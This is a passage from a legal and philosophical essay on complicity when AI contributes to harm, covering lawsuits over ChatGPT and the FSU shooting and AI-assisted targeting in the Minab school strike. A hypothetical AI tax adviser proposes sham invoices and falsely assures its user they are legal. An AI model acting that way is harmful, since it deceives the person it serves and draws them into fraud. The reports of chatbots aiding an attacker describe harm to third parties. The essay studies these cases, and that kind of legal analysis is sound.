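Victims have sued too. The widow of Tiru Chabba, one of the two men who died, filed a federal suit in May, and a survivor followed in August (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss three suits. It argues that it is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The second argument would be hard to make in Europe, where the revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. OpenAI also says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

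No court has yet found OpenAI responsible for the shooting. WUWF's *AG Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) reports that the criminal investigation was still open in September.

### What makes someone an accomplice

Under Florida law, someone who criminally helps a murderer is guilty of murder. Prosecutors have to prove that somebody committed or attempted the crime, that the accomplice did something to help or encourage it, and that she had the required mental state, or mens rea.

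Complicity depends on another person's crime. If a woman lends her brother a ladder for a burglary but he stays at home, she is not an accomplice to burglary because no burglary took place. There was a shooting at Florida State, although a jury has yet to decide whether Ikner was the gunman.

Help can be small, consist only of words, and be unnecessary to the crime. In *State v. Tally* (1894), an Alabama judge who knew that his brothers-in-law were pursuing a man to kill him telegraphed an operator not to deliver a warning. The state's supreme court held that this could make the judge an accomplice even if the man would have died anyway. So OpenAI can't rule out assistance just by pointing out that the information was public. Someone who reads a train timetable aloud to a fleeing robber has helped him, even if the timetable is also on the wall. But the help has to contribute to the crime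 in some way. If the gunman had already settled his plans and ignored the chatbot's answers, they didn't assist him.

Mens rea is much harder to establish. Florida's standard jury instructions require a "conscious intent that the criminal act be done", as well as an act or word meant to help. Knowing about a crime is not quite the same as intending it. In *People v. Lauria* (1967), the owner of a telephone answering service knew that some of his customers were prostitutes. A California court refused to infer that he had conspired with them, because he charged them ordinary rates and had no special stake in their business. The court suggested that knowledge might count for more if the crime were serious. For example, someone who sells a gun after the buyer has named his victim would struggle to argue that he was only interested in making a sale.

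### Would a person have faced murder charges?

In his press release, Uthmeier says that anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as responsible as the perpetrator. He doesn't mention the required mental state, though his claim about murder charges depends on it.

Imagine that a clerk at a university's information desk gives the gunman the same answers as ChatGPT. She takes each of his questions by phone, between dozens of other calls, and never connects one question with another. She may have helped him, but no sensible prosecutor would charge her with murder.

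A roommate who hears every question in order has more reason to worry. Perhaps he grows uneasy but tells himself the questions are for a criminology essay. He deserves blame if he should have called someone, but he is not an accomplice unless he meant the attack to happen. If he knew about the plan and kept answering, a jury could infer that he meant it to happen, and a murder charge would be realistic.

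Uthmeier's claim is true only of a person who understood what was going on. When we read "if ChatGPT were a person", we can easily imagine such a person and so assume the mental state that prosecutors would have to prove.

How much the roommate would have understood depends on the conversations. *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (Brown, 2026) argues that ChatGPT gave neutral information in reply to questions that did not obviously suggest murder. Uthmeier thinks the questions should at least have triggered an alert to the police. If the questions came in a single conversation, ChatGPT had all of them as input, which makes the roommate a better comparison than the clerk.

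But even if the warning signs were obvious, missing them would be negligence rather than murder. The widow's suit alleges that ChatGPT "either defectively failed to connect the dots" or was never properly designed to recognise the threat. That allegation undermines the comparison with murder, because someone who fails to foresee a murder can't intend it. States Newsroom (2026) reports that her lawyers also allege the gunman used ChatGPT as his "co-conspirator", but a conspirator has to agree to the crime. The lawyers plead negligence, which requires no agreement and would be much easier to prove.

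### Whose mind would count?

ChatGPT can't be a defendant, so a prosecutor would need to find the guilty mind elsewhere. Even if goal-directed processing counts as intending, as it might have in Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis, ChatGPT would still have had to aim at the shooting. Aiming to answer a question is different from aiming at whatever the questioner wants to do next. Repeated encouragement to attack would be some evidence of the second aim, but OpenAI says ChatGPT gave no such encouragement. Calling ChatGPT an accomplice would therefore require more evidence, even if it can intend things.

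An employee could be an accomplice if she knew about the plan and deliberately helped with it. No public evidence suggests that anyone at OpenAI did. Its staff must have known that some users would ask for help with violence, but this is much less than knowing about one man's plan. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that Twitter, Facebook and Google had aided and abetted an Islamic State attack on a nightclub in Istanbul. The companies knew that the group's supporters used their platforms, but treated those supporters like other users and had no special connection with the attack.

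That was a civil case about terrorism, so it doesn't settle what Florida's prosecutors can do. ChatGPT also writes its own replies, whereas the platforms mostly carried other people's posts. Uthmeier says AI is "not a silent tool", according to MLex's *Tech companies should be liable for chatbot-assisted crimes, Florida AG says* (2026). This supports the claim that ChatGPT helped, since a composed answer is closer to advice than a hosted video is, but it doesn't show that anyone intended the help.

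An automatic warning wouldn't give the company knowledge of a plan. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, and people planning violence start 10 of them. A filter that catches nine of those 10 and wrongly flags one in every 10,000 harmless conversations would produce about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct. These numbers are invented, but real violence is also rare enough to cause this problem. An employee who opens a flagged conversation and reads a detailed plan does know about it. If she does nothing, she may be badly to blame, but failing to stop the attack would make her an accomplice to murder only if the law gave her a duty to act and she wanted the attack to succeed.

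That leaves OpenAI as a company. American courts usually attribute an employee's mens rea to the company if the employee committed the offence in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. If no employee had a guilty mind, there is nothing to attribute. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let jurors add together what different employees knew about a customer's large cash withdrawals. That method makes sense when each employee knows part of a fact, but it is hard to see how combining what many innocent employees knew could show that the company intended a murder.

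Australia's federal criminal code takes another approach, letting a court find intention, knowledge or recklessness in a "corporate culture" that encouraged or tolerated the offence. This fits List and Pettit's idea that a group can have attitudes that none of its members holds. Florida has subpoenaed the kind of evidence such a court would want, including OpenAI's policies on threats, its training materials and its organisation charts. If the documents showed that managers cared more about quick releases than about dangerous users, they would be evidence of indifference to a risk, but Florida's rule on accomplices requires an intention that the crime take place.

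A charge based on the company's own carelessness would be more plausible. Florida's manslaughter law covers deaths caused by "culpable negligence", which is much worse than ordinary carelessness but doesn't require an intent to kill. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide for its own conduct after three teenagers died in a Pinto whose fuel tank had caught fire, but a jury acquitted the company in 1980. Florida prosecutors would also have to show that OpenAI's failings caused the deaths, even though a gunman chose to fire.

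On September 8, Uthmeier acknowledged that "you can't lock up a company behind bars" and said his office was looking into what executives knew and intended. He wants new legislation that could reach any company with practical control over an AI system's design, training, deployment or safety settings, according to The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026). Penalties might include fines, payments to victims and court-ordered monitoring. Control is a good reason to give a company duties, but if it were enough for guilt, a company could be convicted because somebody misused a carefully designed product. Whether the legislation would go that far depends largely on wording that Uthmeier had not yet published.

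### Committing a crime through an AI

The law deals more easily with a person who uses an AI to commit their own crime. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother gave her baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum, an opium mixture, and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on the mantelpiece, where her small son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder because the boy, who had no guilty mind, was her innocent agent.

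Suppose a bookkeeper falsely tells an AI payment agent that a dead client left her his savings, and the AI transfers the money to her account. The AI has no guilty mind, but that doesn't excuse her. Strictly speaking, the legal doctrine of innocent agency requires the agent to be a person. A court could reach the same result by treating the AI as a tool, since a thief is no less guilty for using a crowbar.

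The doctrine works because the criminal intent was entirely the bookkeeper's. She knew the money wasn't hers and intended to take it, and the AI supplied only the means. The doctrine wouldn't fit the Florida case with the roles reversed, OpenAI as the mother and the gunman as the boy, because OpenAI didn't plan the attack and someone who knowingly shoots people isn't an innocent agent.

### When both helped to form the plan

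A plan that a person and an AI worked out together may fit neither complicity, which requires two guilty minds, nor innocent agency, which requires a single guilty mind behind the whole crime.

In a hypothetical case, a café owner and an AI adviser spend an evening looking for ways to reduce his taxes. He mentions that his cousin has a small company, and the adviser suggests that the café pay it for consulting. The owner asks how much would look reasonable, and the adviser drafts a year's worth of invoices. The cousin has never done any consulting, so filing these invoices would be tax fraud.

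If the owner understands this and files them, he is guilty even though the adviser had the idea, because he adopted it and knew everything that made it a crime. If the adviser were a human accountant, the accountant would be guilty too. The owner would be just as guilty as before, as Blomberg and Hindriks's argument against the pie model would lead us to expect.

But suppose he honestly believes the adviser's assurance that the arrangement is legal. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere misunderstanding of tax law can defeat a charge of wilful tax evasion, even if the misunderstanding is unreasonable. The owner may therefore be innocent. A human accountant who had lied to him would be guilty of committing the fraud through him. Here, the owner is like the boy with the laudanum, but there is no guilty person in the mother's role, so perhaps nobody has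 committed a crime even though the café has filed a year of false invoices.

The owner can't create this gap by avoiding the facts. American courts treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. The owner can therefore be convicted if he suspects that the invoices are false and tells the adviser not to explain them. A developer that stops its staff from investigating credible reports of a specific crime could face the same argument.

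No such gap protects the Florida gunman. He knew that he was going to shoot people, so he would be fully guilty even if ChatGPT had contributed far more than prosecutors allege. A jointly formed plan creates a gap in criminal law only when the person lacks some of the knowledge or intent that the crime requires. In other cases, the person is still guilty, and only the second culprit is missing.

### "Digital co-perpetrators"

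International criminal courts have more experience with crimes that many people plan together. At the International Criminal Court (ICC), co-perpetrators are people who share a common plan and each make an essential contribution to it. Each is guilty of the whole crime, including the parts that others carried out. Every co-perpetrator also needs mens rea, and an AI has none that a court would recognise, so it could not be a co-perpetrator even though the rest of the definition seems to describe a joint decision well.

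Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want judges to adapt the law. They propose treating a military AI system as a "digital co-perpetrator" and the people who knowingly rely on it as accessories, who help with a crime and usually receive a lower sentence. Nobody would put the AI on trial or recognise it as a legal person. (They also propose treating such systems as "digital subordinates", for whom commanders would answer.)

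Scharf and Bazzy's main example is Lavender, an Israeli system that marks people in Gaza as suspected members of Hamas. Analysts approve its recommendations and have reportedly often spent only 20 seconds on each, mostly checking that the target was male. Scharf and Bazzy would extend liability beyond the analysts to the commanders who accepted this procedure, the engineers who built the system, and procurement officers. They think this would also remove a reason to stay ignorant of how a system works.

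Scharf and Bazzy model their approach on the ICC's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader whose men attacked the village of Bogoro. Prosecutors had charged him as a principal, but the judges convicted him as an accessory because he had supplied weapons and organised support for the attack. They compare his role to that of a targeting system, which makes the killing possible but doesn't kill anyone itself.

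Katanga contributed to the crimes of fighters who had guilty minds of their own. But if an AI wrongly marks a teacher as a militant, and the analyst and the pilot both honestly believe it, it is unclear whose crime the engineer has assisted. Calling the AI a co-perpetrator doesn't solve this, because an AI can't commit a crime. An unindicted co-conspirator, by contrast, is someone prosecutors could have charged.

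The proposal also asks for much less knowledge than Katanga's conviction did. Under the ICC's rule on helping a group, it was enough that he knew the group intended to commit the crime. Scharf and Bazzy would go as far as people who only should have known that their contributions enabled a system to bypass legal safeguards. The difference from existing rules is considerable:

| Rule | What the helper must have had in mind |
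|---|---|
| Florida: accomplices | An intention that the crime take place |
| ICC: aiding and abetting | The purpose of making the crime easier |
| ICC: contributing to a group's crime | The aim of furthering the group's criminal purpose, or knowledge that it intends the crime |
| Yugoslavia tribunal: extended joint criminal enterprise | A shared criminal plan, and willingness to risk a further crime that was foreseeable |
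| Scharf and Bazzy's proposal | Knowledge of the danger, or a failure to know what one should have known |

Scharf and Bazzy themselves observe that recklessness and negligence are usually not enough for liability for international crimes. They also criticise other scholars for relying on extended joint criminal enterprise, which the Yugoslavia tribunal set out in its *Tadić* decision of 1999. They describe it as a negligence standard with weak foundations, and note that the ICC has never applied it and that a court in Cambodia rejected it. Yet even that doctrine requires the defendant to have joined a criminal plan, which a procurement officer who buys targeting software has not done.

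They justify the lower standard by appealing to *dolus eventualis*, a concept from continental European law that covers people who foresee a risk of harm and accept it. ICC judges held in the *Bemba* case in 2009 that the court's general rule on intent excludes it. English courts also relied on foresight for about three decades, convicting people of murder for joining in one crime, such as a burglary, while foreseeing that a companion might kill. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court called this a wrong turn because courts had treated foresight as a substitute for intent, when it is only evidence from which a jury may infer intent.

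Scharf and Bazzy could make a stronger argument from scale. Lavender was reportedly right about 90 percent of the time, so a commander who approves 1,000 of its recommendations can be practically certain that about 100 of them are wrong. The ICC's founding treaty defines knowledge to include awareness that a consequence "will occur in the ordinary course of events", which seems to describe the commander well.

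However, he knows only that there will be mistakes, and a mistaken attack isn't always a war crime. Prosecutors would still have to show that he accepted attacks on civilians as such, or broke some other rule whose mental element he satisfied. The 20-second reviews would be strong evidence that he didn't care whether the targets were lawful. That evidence is about his own conduct, and its strength doesn't depend on calling the software a co-perpetrator.

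The argument from scale would also implicate too many companies outside war. Any company with hundreds of millions of users can be nearly certain that some of them will use its product to commit crimes. That includes phone companies and mapmakers, and nobody thinks they are accessories to every crime their customers commit.

### Complicity without a shared purpose

Moral philosophers can use a broader idea of complicity, because they don't have to decide whether to send anyone to prison. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin argue that someone is complicit if she voluntarily contributes to another's wrongdoing and knows, or should know, that she is doing so. She doesn't have to share the wrongdoer's purpose, or even have the participatory intention that Kutz requires.

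One of Lepora and Goodin's cases is the refugee camps in Zaire after the Rwandan genocide of 1994. People who had organised the killings controlled many of the camps, took a share of the aid and used it to regroup. Aid workers hated what these people had done but were still contributing to their power, and some organisations withdrew for that reason. Lepora and Goodin don't conclude that everyone who stayed acted wrongly, because complicity counts against an action but saving refugees' lives may outweigh it.

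They also treat complicity as a matter of degree. Roughly, they multiply how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the contributor is for her own act, and how much the act contributed, then add further blame if she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. The product is zero if any factor is zero, so a chatbot that isn't a responsible agent bears no blame, however much its answers contributed.

For a developer, the responsibility factor depends mainly on knowledge. Suppose an engineer at an AI company improves a chatbot's general ability to answer questions, knowing only that some people misuse chatbots. A manager there learns from testers that the chatbot keeps helping users who have announced violent plans, and releases it anyway to meet a deadline. If a killer later tells the chatbot his plans and it helps him, both employees have contributed to the killing, but the engineer bears almost no blame,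 while the manager's may be considerable. Florida's rule on accomplices would treat them alike, because neither intended a killing.

This seems fairer to developers than a choice between murder and nothing. It also gives weight to OpenAI's point that the information was public, which is almost irrelevant to the act of assistance under the *Tally* case. If a gunman could have found the same answers elsewhere in a minute, ChatGPT's contribution was small, though not necessarily zero. The good that a chatbot does for other users can also justify offering it, as refugees' needs could justify aid. That justification is weaker if an easy precaution would have prevented the harm while keeping most of the good. Aid workers in Zaire often had no such precaution, but a company that controls its own software usually has several.

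Users can also be complicit, though the café owner who files false invoices is not, because he commits the fraud himself. Suppose a recruiter's employer uses an AI to screen applicants. She discovers that it rejects people who took time off for illness, and that her managers know and don't mind. She dislikes the policy but keeps sending the rejections. Her conduct will probably never be a matter for criminal law. On Lepora and Goodin's account, she is still complicit in her employer's wrong, and more so if she could have reopened the rejected files than if her only alternative was to resign.

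One problem with this account is that it makes almost everyone slightly complicit in something. People who write online encyclopedias, for example, know that criminals read them. Lepora and Goodin can reply that tiny contributions made with little knowledge deserve tiny amounts of blame, but then blame depends heavily on what the contributor should have known. For a chatbot's maker, this raises the same questions as the negligence claims in the victims' suits, about what the company had learned from earlier conversations and what it could reasonably have changed. Those suits can lead to compensation and better safeguards without proof that OpenAI wanted the shooting to happen.

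## The Minab school strike: command responsibility for AI-assisted targeting

Outside war, criminal law rarely punishes people for crimes they neither joined nor wanted, but under the doctrine of command responsibility, military commanders can be guilty because they failed to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates under their effective control. Scharf and Bazzy want courts to treat military AI systems as "digital co-perpetrators" and to apply this doctrine to these systems. An American missile strike on a school in Iran is a hard test for the idea, because many people and an AI system seem to have contributed to the strike, and perhaps none of those people knew that the target was a school.

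### What happened at Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. The US military believed the site was a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, according to KEYT. The information behind this belief was about ten years old. Human Rights Watch (2026) found satellite images showing that an inner wall built between February and September 2016 separated the school from the rest of the compound. The school also had its own entrance, without a guard post.

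Counts of the dead differ, but the legal questions are the same whichever figure is right. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that UN investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children, while the town's prosecutor counted 156. Iranian state media reported 182 deaths, 168 of them children.

The US government has published very little about the strike. In April, investigators sent their findings to Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. An official told KEYT that failures going back years needed more study, which caused the later delay. On May 19, Central Command's head, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026)). The findings were still unpublished on October 23, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus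 Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

### Human error or AI?

The military planned its strikes with the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* explains that Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also worked out which unit was best placed to hit a target and suggested weapons and angles of attack. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude, Anthropic's language model, worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

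In March, most of the reporting pointed to human error. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post story whose sources thought the cause was probably a mistake on the target list. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* took the same view. Public information showed a school on the site, and newer satellite images showed the walls and the separate entrance. But reviewers who had only the old information, and did not compare old images with new ones, would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military.

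In September Bloomberg reported on an internal Pentagon review that had not been released. Officials involved in the review cited flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's report, but its headline goes further than the officials did, since AI was only one of the four factors they cited. But according to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target.

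The March and September accounts are easier to reconcile than their headlines suggest, because overreliance on AI is itself a human error. Somebody failed to update the record of the site, and other people may then have trusted Maven to catch such mistakes. How much Maven contributed remains unclear. The choice of target was a joint decision if Maven proposed the school and an officer approved it, but not if planners took the school from an old list and used Maven only to choose a missile.

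Even then, Maven may only have repeated the old mistake in the target database. Suppose an officer knows that the database is wrong about one site in 50, and believes Maven is wrong equally often. When the database and Maven agree, she might put the chance that both are wrong at one in 2,500. But if Maven took the site's description from the database, she has only one source, and the chance is still one in 50. This would be a subtle kind of overreliance, and she could avoid it only if somebody had told her where Maven got its information.

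Maven's weakness at recognising objects probably matters less here than the quality of its records. Air Force Times reports that Pentagon data published in 2024 put Maven's accuracy at roughly 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Even a system that recognised every building in Minab perfectly could have taken the school for part of a naval base if its records listed it that way.

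David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but the bank clerks in the SCHUFA case also made the final decision, so that fact alone doesn't settle who was responsible. To judge the person who approved the strike, we would need to know what they saw, how long they had to decide and whether they had ever rejected a target.

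### The duty to verify

The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and to cancel the attack if it becomes clear that the target isn't one. Human Rights Watch points out that this duty is part of customary law, so it binds the United States even though the country never ratified the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that spells it out.

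Courts judge attackers by the information they had. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried Lothar Rendulic, a German general who had devastated northern Norway because he thought Soviet troops were close behind him. They weren't, but the tribunal acquitted him on that charge because his decision had been reasonable given what he knew. An officer whose screen showed the school as a naval base can make a similar argument. The duty to verify limits this defence, because it covers information attackers could have obtained as well as what they had.

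What is feasible depends on the circumstances. A pilot under fire may have seconds to identify a target. But the strike on Minab hit a fixed building on the opening day of a war that the United States and Israel had started at a time of their choosing. If it takes 15 minutes to compare old and new images of a site, 50 analysts could check 2,000 sites in a ten-hour day. These figures are invented, but at anything like that rate, a check would have been feasible before the war began. Staffing cuts might excuse the analysts who remained, but they are a much weaker excuse for whoever made the cuts and then approved a long list of targets.

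A 2023 revision of the Pentagon's law-of-war manual tells commanders to presume that a building is protected unless the available information indicates that it is a military objective. This presumption would not have saved the school, because the old information did indicate a military objective, so commanders also need to know how old their information is.

Some American politicians have called the strike a mistake. Lawfare, a website on national security law, argues that a mistake in choosing the target does not excuse responsibility if US forces failed to take the required precautions. In that case, the United States would have broken international law and would owe reparations. But a state can break the law without any individual committing a crime, just as a hospital can owe a patient compensation even if none of its doctors committed a crime.

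### Is recklessness enough for a war crime?

On September 17 a UN fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had "committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack" in the strike. The mission wrote that failures to verify the target were the most likely explanation, that these went "beyond mere negligence", and that the US had acted with "the requisite mental element of recklessness" (quoted in Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). American officials had answered none of the mission's three letters, according to Shalev.

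The mission, which is not a court, made its finding about a country, using the standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", which is much lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt. For a criminal conviction, a prosecutor would have to show that a particular person was reckless.

A person is negligent if they fail to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed, and reckless if they notice a serious risk and go ahead without good reason. In its 2003 *Galić* judgment, about the siege of Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that "wilfully" attacking civilians includes doing so recklessly but not negligently. The Irish Centre for Human Rights' *Education under attack during conflict* (2026) notes that recklessness has been considered an appropriate standard for a strike like the one on Minab.

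Convicting an officer is harder under the ICC's rules. Its statute covers "intentionally directing" attacks against civilians or civilian buildings, and its general provisions also require intent and knowledge. An officer who sincerely believed she was attacking a naval base did not intend to attack a school. The ICC's rules matter less here because neither the United States nor Iran has joined the court, but American practice is similar. In 2015 a US aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The Pentagon disciplined 16 people but said there was no war crime, because none of them knew they were attacking a hospital.

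The mission's choice of crime, an indiscriminate attack, is also open to question. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* describes the school as the direct object of a precision strike. A strike that hits exactly the building it was aimed at does not seem indiscriminate. The mission may have reasoned that an attack on an unverified target is not directed at a military objective, but then almost any serious failure to verify would make an attack indiscriminate. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) disputes the mission's reasoning, although it maintains that the United States undoubtedly committed war crimes in Iran. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

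Whether the people who approved the strike were reckless depends on what each of them knew. The military missed a note that one of the targets was a school, according to The Decoder's summary of reporting by the Los Angeles Times and Bloomberg. If an approving officer read this note and went ahead, she was at least reckless, but she may only have been negligent if it was in a database she never opened.

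An intermediate case is an officer who knew nothing about this school but knew that many entries in the databases were years out of date. Philosophers disagree about whether general awareness of a risk is enough for blame, and the same disagreement arises here in law. The case for calling her reckless is fairly good if she chose to skip an easy check. It is weaker if she asked for a check and someone told her that Maven had already done it.

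Nobody outside the government can yet say which of these officers is the real one. Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, wants an inquiry to examine all available information, however secret, including mission records and video footage. The inquiry should also recover what Maven displayed, to whom, and from which sources, since someone may have updated the system since February.

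### From Yamashita to Bemba

Command responsibility applies to superiors who did not take part in the strike, such as a general who never saw the school on a target list but ran the organisation that put it there. An officer who personally approved the strike would instead be responsible for her own act.

The modern doctrine began with the trial of Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines while they killed and tortured tens of thousands of civilians. An American military commission sentenced him to death in December 1945 for failing to control his troops. He said he had not known about the crimes, and American attacks had cut many of his communications. The US Supreme Court let the conviction stand in 1946. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, objecting that nobody had accused Yamashita of ordering the atrocities or even of knowing about them. Critics have since read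 the case as making a general guilty simply because he was in charge.

Later law gave more weight to what a commander knew. In the *High Command* case of 1948, American judges required personal neglect by the commander. The 1977 protocol made superiors responsible if they knew of a crime, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude that one was happening, and did not do what they feasibly could. The Yugoslavia tribunal set out the standard elements in the *Čelebići* case, about a prison camp in Bosnia. Superiors are responsible if they knew or had reason to know that a subordinate was about to commit a crime or had done so, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it. A superior is someone with effective control, which the tribunal defined as the material ability to prevent or punish, and formal rank is neither necessary nor sufficient for this.

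Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the ICC's founding treaty, keeps this structure but changes some details. Military commanders are liable if they knew or "should have known" about the crimes, a standard close to negligence. Civilian superiors are liable only if they knew or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crimes. In both cases, the crimes must also result from the superior's failure to exercise proper control. Reporting the crimes to the authorities can count as dealing with them.

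In 2016, Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician, became the first person the ICC convicted under Article 28. He had sent his militia to the Central African Republic, where his men murdered, raped and looted. Appeals judges acquitted him in 2018 by three votes to two. The majority held that the trial judges had been too quick to find that he failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures, and had given too little weight to the difficulty of investigating troops in another country. A court can't fault a commander just by listing better measures in hindsight, because it must consider what he could actually do at the time.

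Yamashita was executed for crimes he may not have known about, while Bemba, who knew about some of the allegations and had ordered inquiries, was acquitted. The doctrine now focuses much more on what the individual commander did. This is fairer to commanders, but it makes the doctrine harder to apply when decisions pass through many people and a machine.

### "Digital subordinates"

Scharf and Bazzy propose treating a military AI system as a subordinate of the people in charge of it. They start from commanders' duties to train their troops properly, intervene to prevent violations, and discipline those who commit them. For an AI system, training means building it to comply with the laws of war, testing it, and correcting its errors. Intervening means monitoring it and being able to override or halt it. Discipline would fall on the humans responsible for the system, since punishing software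 makes no sense.

Scharf and Bazzy are drawn to command responsibility because it has a lower mental standard. Most war crimes require intent or knowledge, which is hard to prove against someone who trusted a machine. Under command responsibility, that trust is no defence for a commander who "should have known". Commanders must also seek out information that is reasonably available, and can't just rely on what their subordinates tell them. Scharf and Bazzy infer that commanders must not blindly accept an AI system's recommendations either. In Minab, that would mean asking how old the information behind a recommendation was.

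Their examples are Lavender and a second Israeli system, Gospel, which identifies buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender scores Palestinians from 1 to 100 on how closely they resemble known militants, using data such as WhatsApp group membership and frequent changes of phone or address. Everyone above a threshold becomes a target. One Israeli source said the numbers kept changing because the threshold did, depending on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". At one point Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 men.

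Gospel increased the supply of targets from tens a year to hundreds a day, according to the reports Scharf and Bazzy cite. Officers were also under pressure to work faster, and one recalled the demand to "bring us more targets". Under these conditions, a commander's formal power to refuse a target may have little practical effect.

Scharf and Bazzy conclude that command is now spread among more people. Whoever sets Lavender's threshold or picks its training data may have more influence over who dies than an officer in the field. They therefore want courts to treat developers, procurement officers and operators as "de facto commanders", each with authority over a different layer of the system.

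Responsibility in one of their own cases can be assigned without the proposal. In late 2023 the Israeli military used an experimental AI tool to analyse phone calls by Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander, and estimate where he was. Officers approved a strike despite warnings that it would destroy several apartment buildings. It killed Biari and more than 125 civilians. The AI supplied a location, and the officers decided how many deaths they would accept to kill him. If that number was excessive, they are responsible for that decision, just as they would be if an informer had supplied the address.

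The proposal matters more when the AI's own output is wrong. Comparing an AI system with a human analyst in the same role shows where it runs into trouble:

| Element | A human analyst | An AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Effective control | The commander can give orders to the analyst, remove her or report her | The commander can restrict the system or switch it off, but often can't change how it works |
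| Should have known | Earlier errors, complaints, skipped checks | Test results, error rates, earlier wrong targets |
| A crime by the subordinate | Possible, if she was reckless or worse | None, because the system has no mens rea |
| Prevent or punish | Both are possible | Only prevention is possible |

### A subordinate that commits no crime

Command responsibility makes superiors answer for other people's crimes. Article 28 refers to crimes "committed by forces" under the commander's control. Scharf and Bazzy accept that AI lacks agency and intent, so by their own account it can't commit a crime. If an AI system under a general's command misidentifies a school, the general has failed to prevent a disaster, but the system's error is not a crime.

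A defender can reply that the commander is guilty of his own neglect, so it may not matter whether the thing he failed to control had a guilty mind. In the 2005 *Halilović* case, the Yugoslavia tribunal also described command responsibility as responsibility for failing to act, but it still required that subordinates had committed crimes. Without this requirement, a general could be convicted under the laws of war for any serious accident he should have prevented, such as a collision between two of his own trucks.

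The label "digital subordinate" suggests another reply, which is to pretend that the AI is a person and ask what crime that person would have committed. If a human analyst had sent up Lavender's list of 37,000 names, knowing that about one in ten, or some 3,700, were wrong, it would be fair to call that reckless. Lavender doesn't know its error rate in the relevant sense, but the people who run it do, and they can be reckless whether or not we pretend that Lavender is a person.

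The same exercise does not establish command responsibility for the Minab strike. If a human analyst, rather than Maven, had recommended the school because the database listed it as a naval base, she would have made an honest mistake, or at worst a negligent one. She would have committed no war crime, so her commander would have none to answer for. The proposal therefore adds least when everyone trusted information that turned out to be false, which is the kind of case people most often have in mind when they worry about AI.

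Legislators could create a separate offence of failing to supervise a military AI system. It would resemble Australia's offence of failing to prevent foreign bribery, but the result to be prevented would be an event, such as a strike on a protected building, rather than another person's crime. Scharf and Bazzy prefer to rely on judges because they think governments are unlikely to agree on new treaties and might weaken existing ones if they tried. They may be right about the politics, but judges who treat a machine's error as a crime are also making new law, and applying it to defendants who had no warning of it.

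### A subordinate that cannot be punished

A commander who learns of a crime only afterwards must punish or report it, but an AI system cannot be court-martialled. This objection is less serious than the previous one, because the duty to punish is largely a means of prevention. Soldiers who see that looting goes unpunished will loot again. A commander can prevent an AI system's errors from recurring by withdrawing it, narrowing its use or having its makers correct it. Correcting software is in one respect better than punishing a soldier, since the change can reach every copy.

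After the strike on Minab, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). A commander who did nothing after such a strike and then approved a similar one would have far less excuse for the second.

Repair can't fully replace punishment. Bereaved parents in Minab may want somebody to be condemned for what happened, and updating the software doesn't do that. Repair can also destroy evidence if engineers overwrite the version that was running on the day of the strike.

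Scharf and Bazzy propose disciplining the humans behind the system. That is sensible, but it treats those humans, rather than the AI, as the commander's subordinates. A commander who must discipline an analyst for approving targets without looking at them is responsible for the analyst's conduct. If nobody behind the system did anything wrong, discipline would be unjust, however much the parents deserve an answer.

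### Developers without command

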